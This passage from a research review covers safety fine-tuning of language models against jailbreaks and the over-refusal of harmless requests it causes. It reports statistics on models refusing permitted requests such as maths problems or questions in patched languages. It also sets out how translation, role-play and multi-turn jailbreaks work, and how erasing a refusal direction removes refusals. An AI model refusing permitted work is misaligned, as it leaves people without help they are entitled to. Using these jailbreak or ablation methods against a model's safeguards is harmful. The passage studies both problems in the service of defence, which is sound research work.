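| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 47% | 23% | 31% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5% | 47% | 8% | 48% | 8% |

Training a model to refuse at the end of long, manipulative conversations also made it refuse short, harmless questions with no conversation before them. The harmless prompts in these tests were all single questions, so the tests can't show whether the patched models also broke off long harmless conversations, which is the more obvious worry.

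The 8% over-refusal rate for DPO on Qwen2.5 14B is less impressive given how little the patch reduced attack success. On ActorAttack, one of three multi-turn attacks in the study, DPO lowered attack success only from 71.5% to 54.5%. X-Boundary lowered it to 25% with the same over-refusal rate.

Lu and colleagues also added the parts of their training one at a time. They started with circuit breaking against single-message attacks, with ordinary chat already in the training data. Adding the multi-turn attack data raised average over-refusal by 18 to 21 points on the three smaller models. On Qwen2.5 7B, it also cut ActorAttack's success rate from 63% to 15.5%, so the same data provided the protection and caused most of the over-refusal.

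Adding lookalikes reduced over-refusal even though the training data already included ordinary chat, which supports an argument that Gupta and colleagues made but did not test. Again, the reduction was largest on prompts similar to the lookalikes. Lu and colleagues sampled the lookalikes from OR-Bench's large collection and kept them separate from the test prompts. On Qwen2.5 7B, refusals of OR-Bench prompts fell from 34% to 6%, while refusals of XSTest's handwritten questions fell only from 20% to 18%. On the other two small models, XSTest refusals fell by about 10 points, still much less than refusals on OR-Bench.

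The lookalikes reduced safety here too. On Mistral, adding them raised the success rate of one attack from 11.5% to 30%, and the extra training term brought it back down to 13.5%. Lu and colleagues report that adding more lookalikes generally lowers over-refusal and raises attack success. The number they settled on ranged from 50 for the 14B model to 500 for Llama 3 8B, so a developer can't assume that the number chosen for one model will suit another.

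A second team later found that X-Boundary caused a larger increase in over-refusal. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it raised refusals of XSTest's harmless questions from 5.5% to 12.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. Lu and colleagues had measured a rise from 6.8% to 8.4% on the slightly older Llama 3 8B. The 12.8% rate is still well below the 27% that SFT produced on the older model.

TRACE, the paper's own method, trains on single harmful requests but aims to protect against multi-turn attacks. As one penalty setting in the training increased, average attack success fell 7.7 points, from 31.3% to 23.6%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose 35.3 points, from 12.2% to 47.5%. The paper's summary reports a loss of usefulness of at most 1.23 points, but that figure covers only two multiple-choice benchmarks.

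### Larger models are not reliably safer to patch

In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, over-refusal was worse in the smaller model, and they suggest that a larger model is better at distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts that resemble them. Results from Google DeepMind suggest the opposite. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) patched five models, from Gemma 2 2B up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model.

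One study used a form of supervised fine-tuning called consistency training. The model first refuses a plain harmful request, then learns to give the same refusal when a jailbreak disguises that request. The training set had between 830 and 1,330 examples, covering role-play and several other tricks, and no harmless data. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, while refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts rose from 1.9% to 26.9%. On Gemma 2 2B, the same method lowered attack success from 54.4% to 2.1%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 4.8% to 7.8%.

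That test used 105 harmless prompts, so the patched Gemini model's true refusal rate could be from about 18% to 36%. Even 18% is far above its rate before the patch. The automated judge of refusals agreed with the researchers on 79% of a sample chosen to be difficult, so its errors shouldn't change that conclusion either.

Findings also differ on which training method causes less over-refusal. Lu and colleagues found less after DPO than after SFT on all four models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, DPO raised the refusal rate on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts to 36.2%, nearly 10 points higher than consistency training did, although DPO did slightly better on XSTest.

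Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out harmless data to compare the methods in isolation. They expect that adding it, as is usual, would deal with the over-refusal. Judging by the smaller models, it would reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it.

### Why the numbers differ so much

Each row below compares a model before and after patching. The harmless prompts differ between studies, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

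| Source | Patch | Attack share of training data | Harmless training data | Attack success | Harmless test prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Past tense, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2% | Ordinary chat | 74% → 24% | Same topics as the attacks | 3% → 6% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Past tense, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | Ordinary chat | 74% → 0% | Same topics as the attacks | 3% → 61% |
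| Lu and colleagues | Multi-turn, SFT, Llama 3 8B | 33% | Ordinary chat | 58.5% → 19.5% | Borderline questions | 9% → 37% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Mostly role-play, Random-Mixed, Llama 3 8B | 50% | Lookalikes | 11.5% → 7.9% | Jailbreak-shaped | 22% → 30% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Mostly role-play, Random, Llama 3 8B | 100% | None | 11.5% → 3.1% | Jailbreak-shaped | 22% → 79% |
| Irpan and colleagues | Several tricks, Gemma 2 2B | 100% | None | 54.4% → 2.1% | Jailbreak-shaped | 5% → 8% |
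| Irpan and colleagues | Several tricks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | None | 67.8% → 2.9% | Jailbreak-shaped | 2% → 27% |

The share of attack examples in the training data strongly affects over-refusal within a single experiment but predicts very little across experiments. Over-refusal rose 25 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was trained only on attack examples, and 58 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data was 70% ordinary chat. Developers therefore can't use this table to choose a safe proportion of attack examples.

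The most puzzling contrast is between Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Both were patched using only attack examples and tested on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, yet refusals rose 56 points in one model and 3 in the other. The models and attacks differ, but part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose which version to report. Irpan and colleagues trained each model at several learning rates, which set how far each batch of examples moves the weights, and kept the version that best balanced blocking attacks with answering harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues used a single learning rate and reported the model halfway through its attack data. Some of the Gemini versions that Irpan and colleagues passed over had smaller safety gains but refused fewer harmless prompts than the ones they reported.

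Over-refusal shows no consistent pattern with model size. The 3B Llama fared worse than the 8B, the two Qwen models were both at 47% after SFT, and the commercial model had the largest rise in the DeepMind experiments.

Longer training on attacks seems to increase over-refusal. Lu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B after every 100 training steps and found that over-refusal rose as attack success fell, so stopping early is one way to limit it. The training data still matters more than the number of steps, since the longest of the past-tense runs caused the least over-refusal.

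But a stronger defence need not mean more refusals. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) patched the open model gpt-oss-20b against role-play jailbreaks in two ways, starting from the same 100 harmful requests. One was the consistency training that Irpan and colleagues used. In the other, the model wrote its own answers to the disguised requests during training, and a frozen copy of the model, given only the plain request, scored them word by word.

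Han and colleagues then trained an attacker model to break each version, and it failed on all 83 test requests against both. They report that the first patch caused significantly more over-refusal than the other, but they don't give a rate. Training for the first patch also made nine passes through its examples, compared with five for the other, and it ruined the model's exam scores, so the over-refusal may have been part of a more general breakdown.

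## Why does refusal spread to harmless requests, and what limits it?

Fine-tuning a model only on attacks and refusals doesn't penalize it for refusing harmless requests that share the attack's framing. A toy model with one adjustable number shows why training encourages this over-refusal and why adding harmless prompts that resemble the attack helps limit it.

### A toy model

Suppose a model gives each request a score and refuses when the score is above 0:

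$$s = 4h + wf - 2$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $f$ is 1 if the request has the attack's framing, such as the retired locksmith. The weight $w$ sets how much the framing counts towards refusal. Before the patch, $w$ is −3, so the framing counts as a sign of safety.

| Request | Before the patch ($w=-3$) | Patched on attacks only ($w=+3$) | Patched on attacks and lookalikes ($w=-1$) |
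|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless | −2, answers | −2, answers | −2, answers |
| Framed harmless | −5, answers | **+1, refuses** | −3, answers |
| Plain harmful | +2, refuses | +2, refuses | +2, refuses |
| Framed harmful | **−1, answers** | +5, refuses | +1, refuses |

Any $w$ above −2 and no higher than 2 gets all four right, but training on attacks alone does nothing to keep $w$ in that range. Suppose the probability of refusal is $\sigma(s)$, where $\sigma$ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Supervised fine-tuning on framed harmful requests then minimises $-\log\sigma(w+2)$. This loss is 0.31 at $w=-1$ and 0.007 at $w=+3$, and it keeps falling as $w$ grows. Continued training therefore pushes $w$ past 2, which fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that over-refusal rose the longer they trained.

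Pairing each attack with one benign lookalike prompt adds a second loss, $-\log\sigma(2-w)$, which grows with $w$. The total loss is smallest at $w=0$, and $w$ passes through −1 on its way there from −3. Harmless prompts without the framing have $f=0$, so they don't affect $w$.

The toy model leaves out a lot. In a real model, training can also change the constant −2. Training only on refusals would raise it, and the model would start refusing plain harmless requests, as the Llama models did in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. Adding ordinary chat to the training data would keep the constant down, which may be why it helped so much in the past-tense experiment.

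The toy example also assumes that the model always detects harm, which jailbreaks are designed to prevent. Suppose an attack is disguised so that the model registers only $h=0.25$. Blocking it now requires a $w$ above 1, while sparing framed harmless requests still requires a $w$ of 2 or less, so the range of $w$ that does both shrinks from four units to one. If the model registers no harm at all, no value of $w$ works. Adding lookalikes can then prevent refusals of harmless requests only by letting attacks through, which may explain some of the safety that real models lost when researchers added them.

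### Harmless cues in harmful prompts

Real prompts contain many cues that could serve as $f$. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for them in the harmful prompts used for safety training. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful prompt without its harmful intent. For example, GPT-4o rewrote a question about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office as one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally and securely. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it.

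They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which at first refused only 3.6% of the rewrites. After supervised fine-tuning on the harmful prompts alone, it refused all the rewrites. A second model, trained with harmless data carrying 80% of the weight, still refused 71.4%. They also made looser rewrites, such as a question about safely obtaining documents from an office, and the second model refused 45.4% of the loosest ones. Refusal was therefore most common for requests that most resembled the training prompts.

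These test questions are rewrites of the training prompts, so they show the effect at its strongest. But the same pattern appeared in Koala, a separate set of ordinary user questions. Xue and colleagues compared activations inside a fine-tuned Llama 2 and found that the questions it refused were closer to the triggers than the questions it answered were.

Their fix is to train the model to answer the triggers. For the harmless part of the training data, they used 248 such examples instead of about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table shows the results for the uncensored Llama 3.

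| Share of prompts | Before training | Refusals and Alpaca | Refusals and triggers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary questions refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original level, but in this experiment refusals stayed above that level on all five harmless test sets. The Alpaca result, in which the model refused nearly all school maths, is also suspiciously bad. Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept over-refusal to 6% with a similar number of ordinary conversations, so the training behind the Alpaca result probably gave refusal examples far too much weight.

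A comparison that doesn't depend on Alpaca is more convincing. Building the harmless data from looser rewrites raised refusals on Koala from 21.1% to between 54.6% and 60.3%, about the same as with Alpaca. It also reduced the share of harmful requests that got through from 8.0% to between 3.5% and 4.2%. So harmless examples best prevent refusals of harmless requests when they closely resemble the harmful ones, as Gupta and colleagues argued, but here too they let more harmful requests through.

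### Refusals that all sound the same

Both the prompts and the answers in safety data can contribute to over-refusal. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that only 4.8% of the two-token sequences in WildJailbreak's answers were distinct (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. Two other safety datasets were less repetitive, at 10.3% and 15.2%. Liu and colleagues argue that a model memorises these stock refusals and then produces them for harmless prompts too.

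The paper's main experiment doesn't establish this because it varied the amount of safety data but not its repetitiveness. Fine-tuning a 1B Llama on 100,000 examples produced a false refusal rate of 63% with no safety data and 84% when safety data made up 40% of the examples. A rate of 63% without any safety data is also hard to believe, and the paper defines the measure ambiguously. The paper reports that an extra training term cut false refusals by 35 points. It describes the term as a penalty on activations that vary mainly along a few directions, but the printed formula rewards such activations, so the improvement can't confirm the paper's explanation.

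Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, ran a cleaner test. They trained models on the same 256 harmful prompts and 1,024 ordinary instructions each time, and changed only the format of the answers to the harmful prompts. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Answer to each harmful training prompt | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
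|---|---:|---:|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% | 4% |
| Refusal in one of 15 wordings, then a reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, without naming the request | 66% | 2% |
| Reason only, naming the request and its harm | 80% | 5% |

The polite opening did almost as much damage as the stock refusal, although it has nothing to do with safety. With any fixed opening, the model seems to learn which prompts call for those words, and the rest of the answer follows from them. Varying the wording recovered half as much as dropping the refusal sentence did. Naming the request helped further, perhaps because an answer that mentions counterfeiting money ties the refusal to counterfeiting instead of to money.

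Kim and Kim tested that kind of link directly. They trained five models, each with its own chosen word, such as "shoot", and added the stock refusal only to training answers where the prompt contained that word. Each model answered a smaller share of harmless questions containing its own word than the other four did. If the word made no difference, this would happen for all five about 1 time in 3,000. The effects were modest. The "shoot" model answered 72% of harmless questions with that word, compared with 88–90% for the other four, and the "money" model was only 6 points below the rest on questions with its word.

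Dropping the refusal sentence and naming the request raised Mistral 7B's rate of harmful answers on MaliciousInstruct from 0% to 8%. Kim and Kim also started from base models with no safety training. A patch starts from a model that already refuses in stock phrases, and a few hundred varied answers may not undo that.

### What changes inside the model

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied the internal mechanism in small models trained on an artificial language, and ran similar tests on Llama. Every request in the language combines a task with an object, and whether it is safe depends on both. Designing a bomb is harmful, but designing a bicycle or telling the history of bombs is not. Safety fine-tuning made small weight changes that separated the model's activations for safe and unsafe requests into two clusters. Jailbreaks worked because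 their activations stayed close to those of safe requests. A patch has to move the jailbreaks' activations into the unsafe cluster, and it may also move those of harmless requests with the same framing, which probably start out close by.

The same year, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, according to the abstract published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. To find the refusal direction $r$, researchers average the points for harmful prompts, average the points for harmless prompts, and subtract one average from the other. With $r$ scaled to length 1, they can strengthen or erase it in any activation $x$:

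$$x' = x + \alpha r \qquad\qquad x' = x - (x\cdot r)\,r$$

Erasing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore works somewhat like the score in the toy model. If a patch made role-play framing shift activations along this direction, the model would refuse harmless role-play as well as harmful role-play.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, of incomplete questions, and of requests that treat the model as human. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet strengthening any of the 11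 made that model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model gave a moral judgement or said that it has no body.

At rates that close to 100%, differences between directions would be hard to see. Adding a direction by hand is also much cruder than training, so a patch may still be able to separate the two kinds of prompt. Joad and colleagues describe work by Zhang and Sun (2026) that split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal. If that split is right, a patch could strengthen the refusal direction without making the model any better at detecting harm.

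Repetitive refusals may partly explain why so few directions control refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, linked repeated refusal openings to a concentrated refusal signal in a 1B model. Varying the openings could spread the signal out and make refusal harder to erase, but it might not reduce over-refusal.

Training against attacks doesn't necessarily spread the refusal signal across more components. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that after Llama 2 7B was trained with disturbances added to its activations, two components accounted for about 75% of the variation in the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, a larger share than after ordinary safety training.

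*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed such a change step by step. The researchers trained Mistral 7B against attacks that an automated search kept updating, and compared it with a run of the same length on ordinary chat. The attack success rates below come from a fixed set of attacks.

| Training step | Adversarial: attack success | Adversarial: safe XSTest questions refused | Ordinary chat: attack success | Ordinary chat: safe XSTest questions refused |
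|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 66.4% | 58.8% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 22.8% | 57.8% | 7.6% |

At step 50 the model looked perfectly safe but gave no useful answer to any of 60 harmless requests. By step 500 it answered more readily, but new attacks made for that version succeeded 61.3% of the time.

Between steps 100 and 250, the direction that best controlled refusal moved from a late layer to the first, while the signal remained almost one-dimensional throughout. Erasing up to three directions at the first layer at step 500 stopped all the fixed attacks, but it also raised XSTest refusals to 96.8%. In the 2024 result, erasing the direction had removed refusals, so this may not be the same kind of direction. Either way, Lan and colleagues found no sign that training had given the model separate controls for harmful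 and harmless requests. They studied one run of each kind on a single model that started without safety training, so a patched chat model might behave differently.

### Training the model to ignore the framing

Lookalike benign data changes which prompts the model learns to answer, and varied or specific refusals change the wording it learns. Consistency training instead takes its target from how the model already handles the plain request. Irpan and colleagues tested two versions. The output version is the supervised fine-tuning described in the previous section. The activation version penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the disguised prompt and the original model's activations on the plain one, over the text both prompts share at the end. It does not train on the answer.

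In the toy model, ignoring the framing means $w=0$, which is a good outcome. But the output version, when trained only on harmful requests, minimises the same loss as any other refusal training and can overshoot in the same way. The activation version can't overshoot as easily, because its loss corresponds to the squared difference between the framed score, $w+2$, and the plain score, 2. This equals $w^2$, which is smallest at $w=0$ even without harmless examples.

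The results on Gemini 2.5 Flash are consistent with this. Averaged over the test sets, the model answered 88.3% of harmless prompts after training with the activation version and 75.5% after training with the output version. However, attacks still succeeded 38.1% of the time with the activation version, compared with 5.7% with the output version, so the activation version may have caused less over-refusal because it changed the model less. Using both together gave almost the same result as using the output version alone.

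Training a model on its own answers does not by itself prevent over-refusal. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of its own, it answered significantly more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues trained a model on its own safe answers, and over-refusal still rose sharply.

Only lookalike benign data has been through a test with a control run on ordinary data.

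| Remedy | What it changes | Main comparison | Control run on ordinary data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike benign data | Which prompts the model learns to answer | Gupta and colleagues: attacks with and without lookalikes | Yes |
| Varied or specific refusals | The wording of the refusals | Kim and Kim: same prompts, different answers | No |
| Consistency training, output version | The source of the refusals | Irpan and colleagues: DPO, an older model's answers and the unpatched model | No |
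| Consistency training, activation version | Activations while the model reads the prompt | Irpan and colleagues: the output version and the unpatched model | No |

Kim and Kim's comparison still isolates the effect of wording, because everything else in the training data stayed the same. Consistency training was tested without that control, so it is unclear how much of the change in Gemini came from further training of any kind.

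A developer could combine these remedies, since they act on different parts of the training data. For the locksmith patch, the harmful examples could end in refusals that name the burglary, and each harmless lookalike could be paired with the model's own answer to the same request without the locksmith framing. This would train the model to ignore the framing in both harmful and harmless requests. None of these experiments tested that combination.

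## Does patching a language make a model refuse harmless requests in that language?

Patching a language can make a model refuse many more harmless requests in that language, but this is avoidable. In one experiment that patched 44 languages, the average over-refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 19.8% in one model, barely changed in another and fell in two others.

In the toy model from the previous section, $f$ marked requests with the locksmith framing, but it could also mark requests in Welsh. If every Welsh example in a patch ends in a refusal, training raises the weight on Welsh itself.

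### Translation as a jailbreak

Early chat models learned many languages in pretraining, but their developers taught them to refuse mostly in English. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages and tried the requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. It gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the English requests, 10.2% of the translated ones, and 28.3% of those in Bengali. An attacker who tried every language would have gotten an unsafe answer to 44.8% of the requests.

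Machine-translated prompts produced unsafe answers 11.2% of the time, slightly more often than human-translated prompts, so an attacker does not need to know the language.

Deng and colleagues also built an early language patch called Self-Defence. The model writes its own training data from a few English examples, which include unsafe requests with safe answers and ordinary questions with helpful answers. It then translates everything into the languages that need protection. The main test used 50 English examples, 30% of them unsafe, which became 500 examples in ten languages.

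After three passes through this data, unsafe answers to translated requests fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. When the translated request came with a well-known role-play jailbreak, they fell from 80.9% to 60.0%. The patch may not have caused the second improvement. A follow-up experiment on a smaller sample varied the share of unsafe examples and included a run with none as a control.

| Unsafe examples in training data | Safe answers to translated requests | Safe answers with role-play added | Accuracy on sentence logic (XNLI) | Accuracy on common-sense questions (X-CSQA) |
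|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 82.3% | 37.0% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| 30% | 93.0% | 34.0% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| 70% | 95.3% | 69.0% | 31.7% | 50.0% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 23.3% | 47.2% |

The model with 30% unsafe examples did no better than the control against the role-play jailbreak, but about 11 points better against plain translated requests.

Usefulness, the average of the last two columns, fell from 46.7% to 35.3% as the share of unsafe examples rose from 0% to 100%. Deng and colleagues suspect that the brief refusals in the training data caused the drop. They did not count refusals of harmless questions, but one score suggests that there were some. XNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, so random guessing would get about 33% right. The model trained only on unsafe examples got 23.3%. A model that had only lost ability would still score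 about 33%, so this one may have given no answer to some questions.

### A patch in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on MSafeTemp and counted how often they refused harmless requests. The dataset uses templates to create harmless prompts in each language that resemble harmful ones. For example, "How do I get into [place] without [person] noticing?" is harmful when filled in with a neighbour's flat and its owner, but harmless with a party room and the birthday guest. The Turkish training data includes both versions, so the language alone doesn't indicate whether the model should refuse.

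The training data came from 2,000 harmful English prompts. Each prompt yielded a template and two paraphrases in each of 44 languages, and each of these had up to five harmful fillings. The main test set came from a different source, the public benchmark HarmBench, and had 200 requests in 60 languages, 16 of which were absent from the training data.

In supervised fine-tuning, refusals made up 10.5% of the training signal, harmless prompts made for the patch 16%, and general instructions the other 73.5%. Some of the harmless prompts were included because nearly all the short requests in the safety data otherwise ended in refusals, which could have taught the model to refuse short requests regardless of language.

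The second stage was DPO on the model's own answers. Training favoured refusals over unsafe answers to harmful prompts, and helpful answers over unnecessary refusals to harmless ones. If the model hadn't refused a harmless prompt, Neuwinger and colleagues instructed it to write a refusal. By this stage the model rarely gave unsafe answers, so few harmful prompts produced a usable pair. For Apertus, a Swiss open model, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs trained it to answer and only 5,088 trained it to refuse.

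The table shows each model before the patch, after SFT alone, and after both SFT and DPO. The first three numeric columns give results on HarmBench requests or their harmless counterparts.

| Model | Attack success, average across languages | Over-refusal, average across languages | Over-refusal, English only | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 10.3% → 10.3% → 10.1% | 52.5% → 26.4% → 49.8% |
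| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 6.4% → 6.4% → 5.8% | 4.6% → 35.7% → 24.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 20.8% → 10.2% → 6.2% | 82.6% → 27.4% → 34.6% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 33.0% → 16.4% → 7.7% | 83.2% → 45.6% → 38.4% |

The damage is clearest in Olmo. Its over-refusal rate in English stayed at about 10%, while its average across languages rose tenfold after SFT. A developer who tested the matched pairs only in English would have missed the increase.

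Olmo's over-refusal rate started low partly because its refusal training had little effect outside English, which was the problem the patch was meant to fix. Before the patch, it answered 1.3% of harmful requests in English and 21.5% on average across languages. A model that refuses almost nothing in Estonian will also refuse few harmless requests in Estonian. Some increase was therefore unavoidable if the model was to start refusing harmful requests in such languages, but after SFT the average over-refusal rate was nearly three times the English rate, and after DPO it was still about twice as high.

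In the two Apertus models, the patch ended up reducing both kinds of error. Before the patch, they refused 21% and 33% of the harmless English prompts, so there was a lot of overcaution for the new data to correct. The small rise in Apertus 8B after SFT and the remaining difference in Llama after DPO could both be due to chance.

Many of the extra refusals after SFT were probably partial ones. Neuwinger and colleagues had other models re-judge 5,000 answers from Llama and Apertus 8B. When they counted only full refusals, most of the over-refusal caused by SFT disappeared. The sample did not include Olmo, where the increase was largest. The disputed "benign" labels mentioned earlier also make all these rates less certain, though they matter less for changes measured on the same prompts.

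### Where the tests disagree

Refusals on OR-Bench, the large set of borderline English prompts, often moved in the opposite direction to refusals on the multilingual pairs. SFT halved Olmo's refusals on OR-Bench but increased them tenfold on the multilingual pairs, and DPO then partly reversed both changes. If Olmo were tested only on OR-Bench, the SFT patch would appear to have made it less overcautious.

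OR-Bench exaggerates the damage to Llama. After both stages, the model refused 24.8% of OR-Bench prompts, up from 4.6%, although its refusal rate on the multilingual pairs had almost returned to its starting level. The judge used by Neuwinger and colleagues estimated that about a fifth of OR-Bench prompts are harmful. If so, the original Llama was answering many prompts it should have refused, and much of the rise could be correct refusals.

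SFT and DPO raised over-refusal of harmless requests inside jailbreak framings from 10.0% to 21.3% in Olmo, from 8.2% to 10.3% in Llama and from 5.3% to 8.5% in Apertus 8B. The training data included framed harmless prompts, which may explain the small increases in Llama and Apertus. Attack success inside the same framings fell from 22–32% to 1% or less in all three models.

The general instruction data also reduced over-refusal, but on English security prompts rather than on the multilingual pairs. Neuwinger and colleagues trained Apertus from its base model once with the general data and once without it. After SFT, over-refusal on the multilingual pairs was about the same, at 13.5% with the general data and 12.5% without it. On 750 harmless English prompts about computer security, it was 4.6% with the general data and 38.7% without it. In Apertus v1.5, the corresponding rates on the security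 prompts were 5.2% and 66.6%. The matched pairs had kept the model answering harmless requests that resembled the patch data, but it needed the general data to keep answering less similar ones. DPO brought the 38.7% and 66.6% rates below 5%.

Neuwinger and colleagues report no control run on the general data alone, so some of the changes in the finished models may not come from the safety examples. The fall in OR-Bench refusals is the hardest change to attribute to the safety examples, because the researchers had filtered the general data to remove every reply that opened with a refusal.

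### What the averages hide

Llama's average over-refusal rate hardly changed, but its rates for individual languages changed considerably. This table compares the original models with those that had both stages of training.

| Language | In the patch? | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| French | Yes | 24.0% → 4.8% | 7.3% → 17.4% | 8.4% → 2.7% |
| Vietnamese | Yes | 18.9% → 6.6% | 7.3% → 21.9% | 14.5% → 1.9% |
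| Korean | Yes | 5.4% → 10.3% | 1.1% → 36.2% | 1.0% → 5.9% |
| Turkish | Yes | 7.6% → 7.0% | 0.9% → 32.3% | 1.1% → 9.5% |
| Swahili | Yes | 7.1% → 10.5% | 0.3% → 45.1% | 5.8% → 5.6% |
| Yoruba | Yes | 0.0% → 27.3% | 0.6% → 9.7% | 0.0% → 14.7% |
| Welsh | No | 3.4% → 10.2% | 5.4% → 7.2% | 2.9% → 13.3% |
| Irish | No | 3.5% → 12.0% | 4.4% → 27.1% | 0.0% → 14.8% |
| Average of 43 patched languages, without English | Yes | 11.4% → 6.5% | 2.6% → 22.1% | 4.6% → 4.8% |
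| Average of 16 unpatched languages | No | 6.9% → 5.7% | 2.3% → 14.1% | 4.0% → 6.8% |

After patching, Llama refused harmless requests less often in French and Vietnamese but more often in Turkish and Yoruba. In both Llama and Apertus, over-refusal tended to fall in languages where it had been high and rise in languages where it had been close to zero. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because an unusually high or low first measurement tends to be followed by a more typical one. But chance can't explain why Olmo's over-refusal rose in 42 of the 43 patched languages.

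In Olmo, the patch cut attack success in Swahili from 20.3% to 1.0% but raised over-refusal in that language from 0.3% to 45.1%.

Amharic was the only exception among Olmo's patched languages. Over-refusal there fell from 0.6% to zero, and attack success rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The patch may have taught Olmo enough Amharic to write harmful answers that it couldn't write before. Akinode and colleagues also saw signs of this problem.

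The figures for single languages are less reliable than the averages because the judge was able to score fewer than 30 answers in some languages. For example, Apertus's 27.3% refusal rate in Yoruba could reflect three refusals in eleven answers.

### Hausa

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, built a patch for a single language, Hausa, which is a major West African language, and tested it on Qwen2.5 7B. They machine-translated harmful prompts with safe answers from an English dataset. People then corrected 3,000 of the examples, restoring harmful intent that the translation had softened and replacing Western organisations with local ones. Another 7,000 examples were left uncorrected.

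The evaluation used 500 harmful Hausa prompts and a set of harmless questions written by native speakers, with Gemini as the judge. The helpfulness score counts a partly helpful answer as half, and the quality score counts a medium-quality answer as half.

| Training | Harmful prompts "refused" | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
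| None | 100% | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| SFT, 3,000 corrected examples | 100% | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| SFT, all 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| DPO after SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DPO after SFT, all 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

The original model's perfect refusal score mostly reflected its weak Hausa. When asked in Hausa how to steal candles from a shop, it produced a garbled description of the shop. Gemini labelled each answer either safe or unsafe, and this one counted as safe because it contained no harmful help. Lemofouet and colleagues reported the share of safe answers as the refusal rate, though they acknowledge that the model seemed safe because its Hausa was poor. Every version scored 100%, so the experiment can't show whether the patch made the model any safer.

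SFT on the corrected examples quadrupled refusals of harmless questions. For example, the patched model refused to name the ruler of Kano, a city in northern Nigeria. The training data came entirely from a collection of harmful prompts, and Lemofouet and colleagues don't mention adding any ordinary conversations. The result fits the pattern in English, where patches made only of attacks and refusals caused the most over-refusal.

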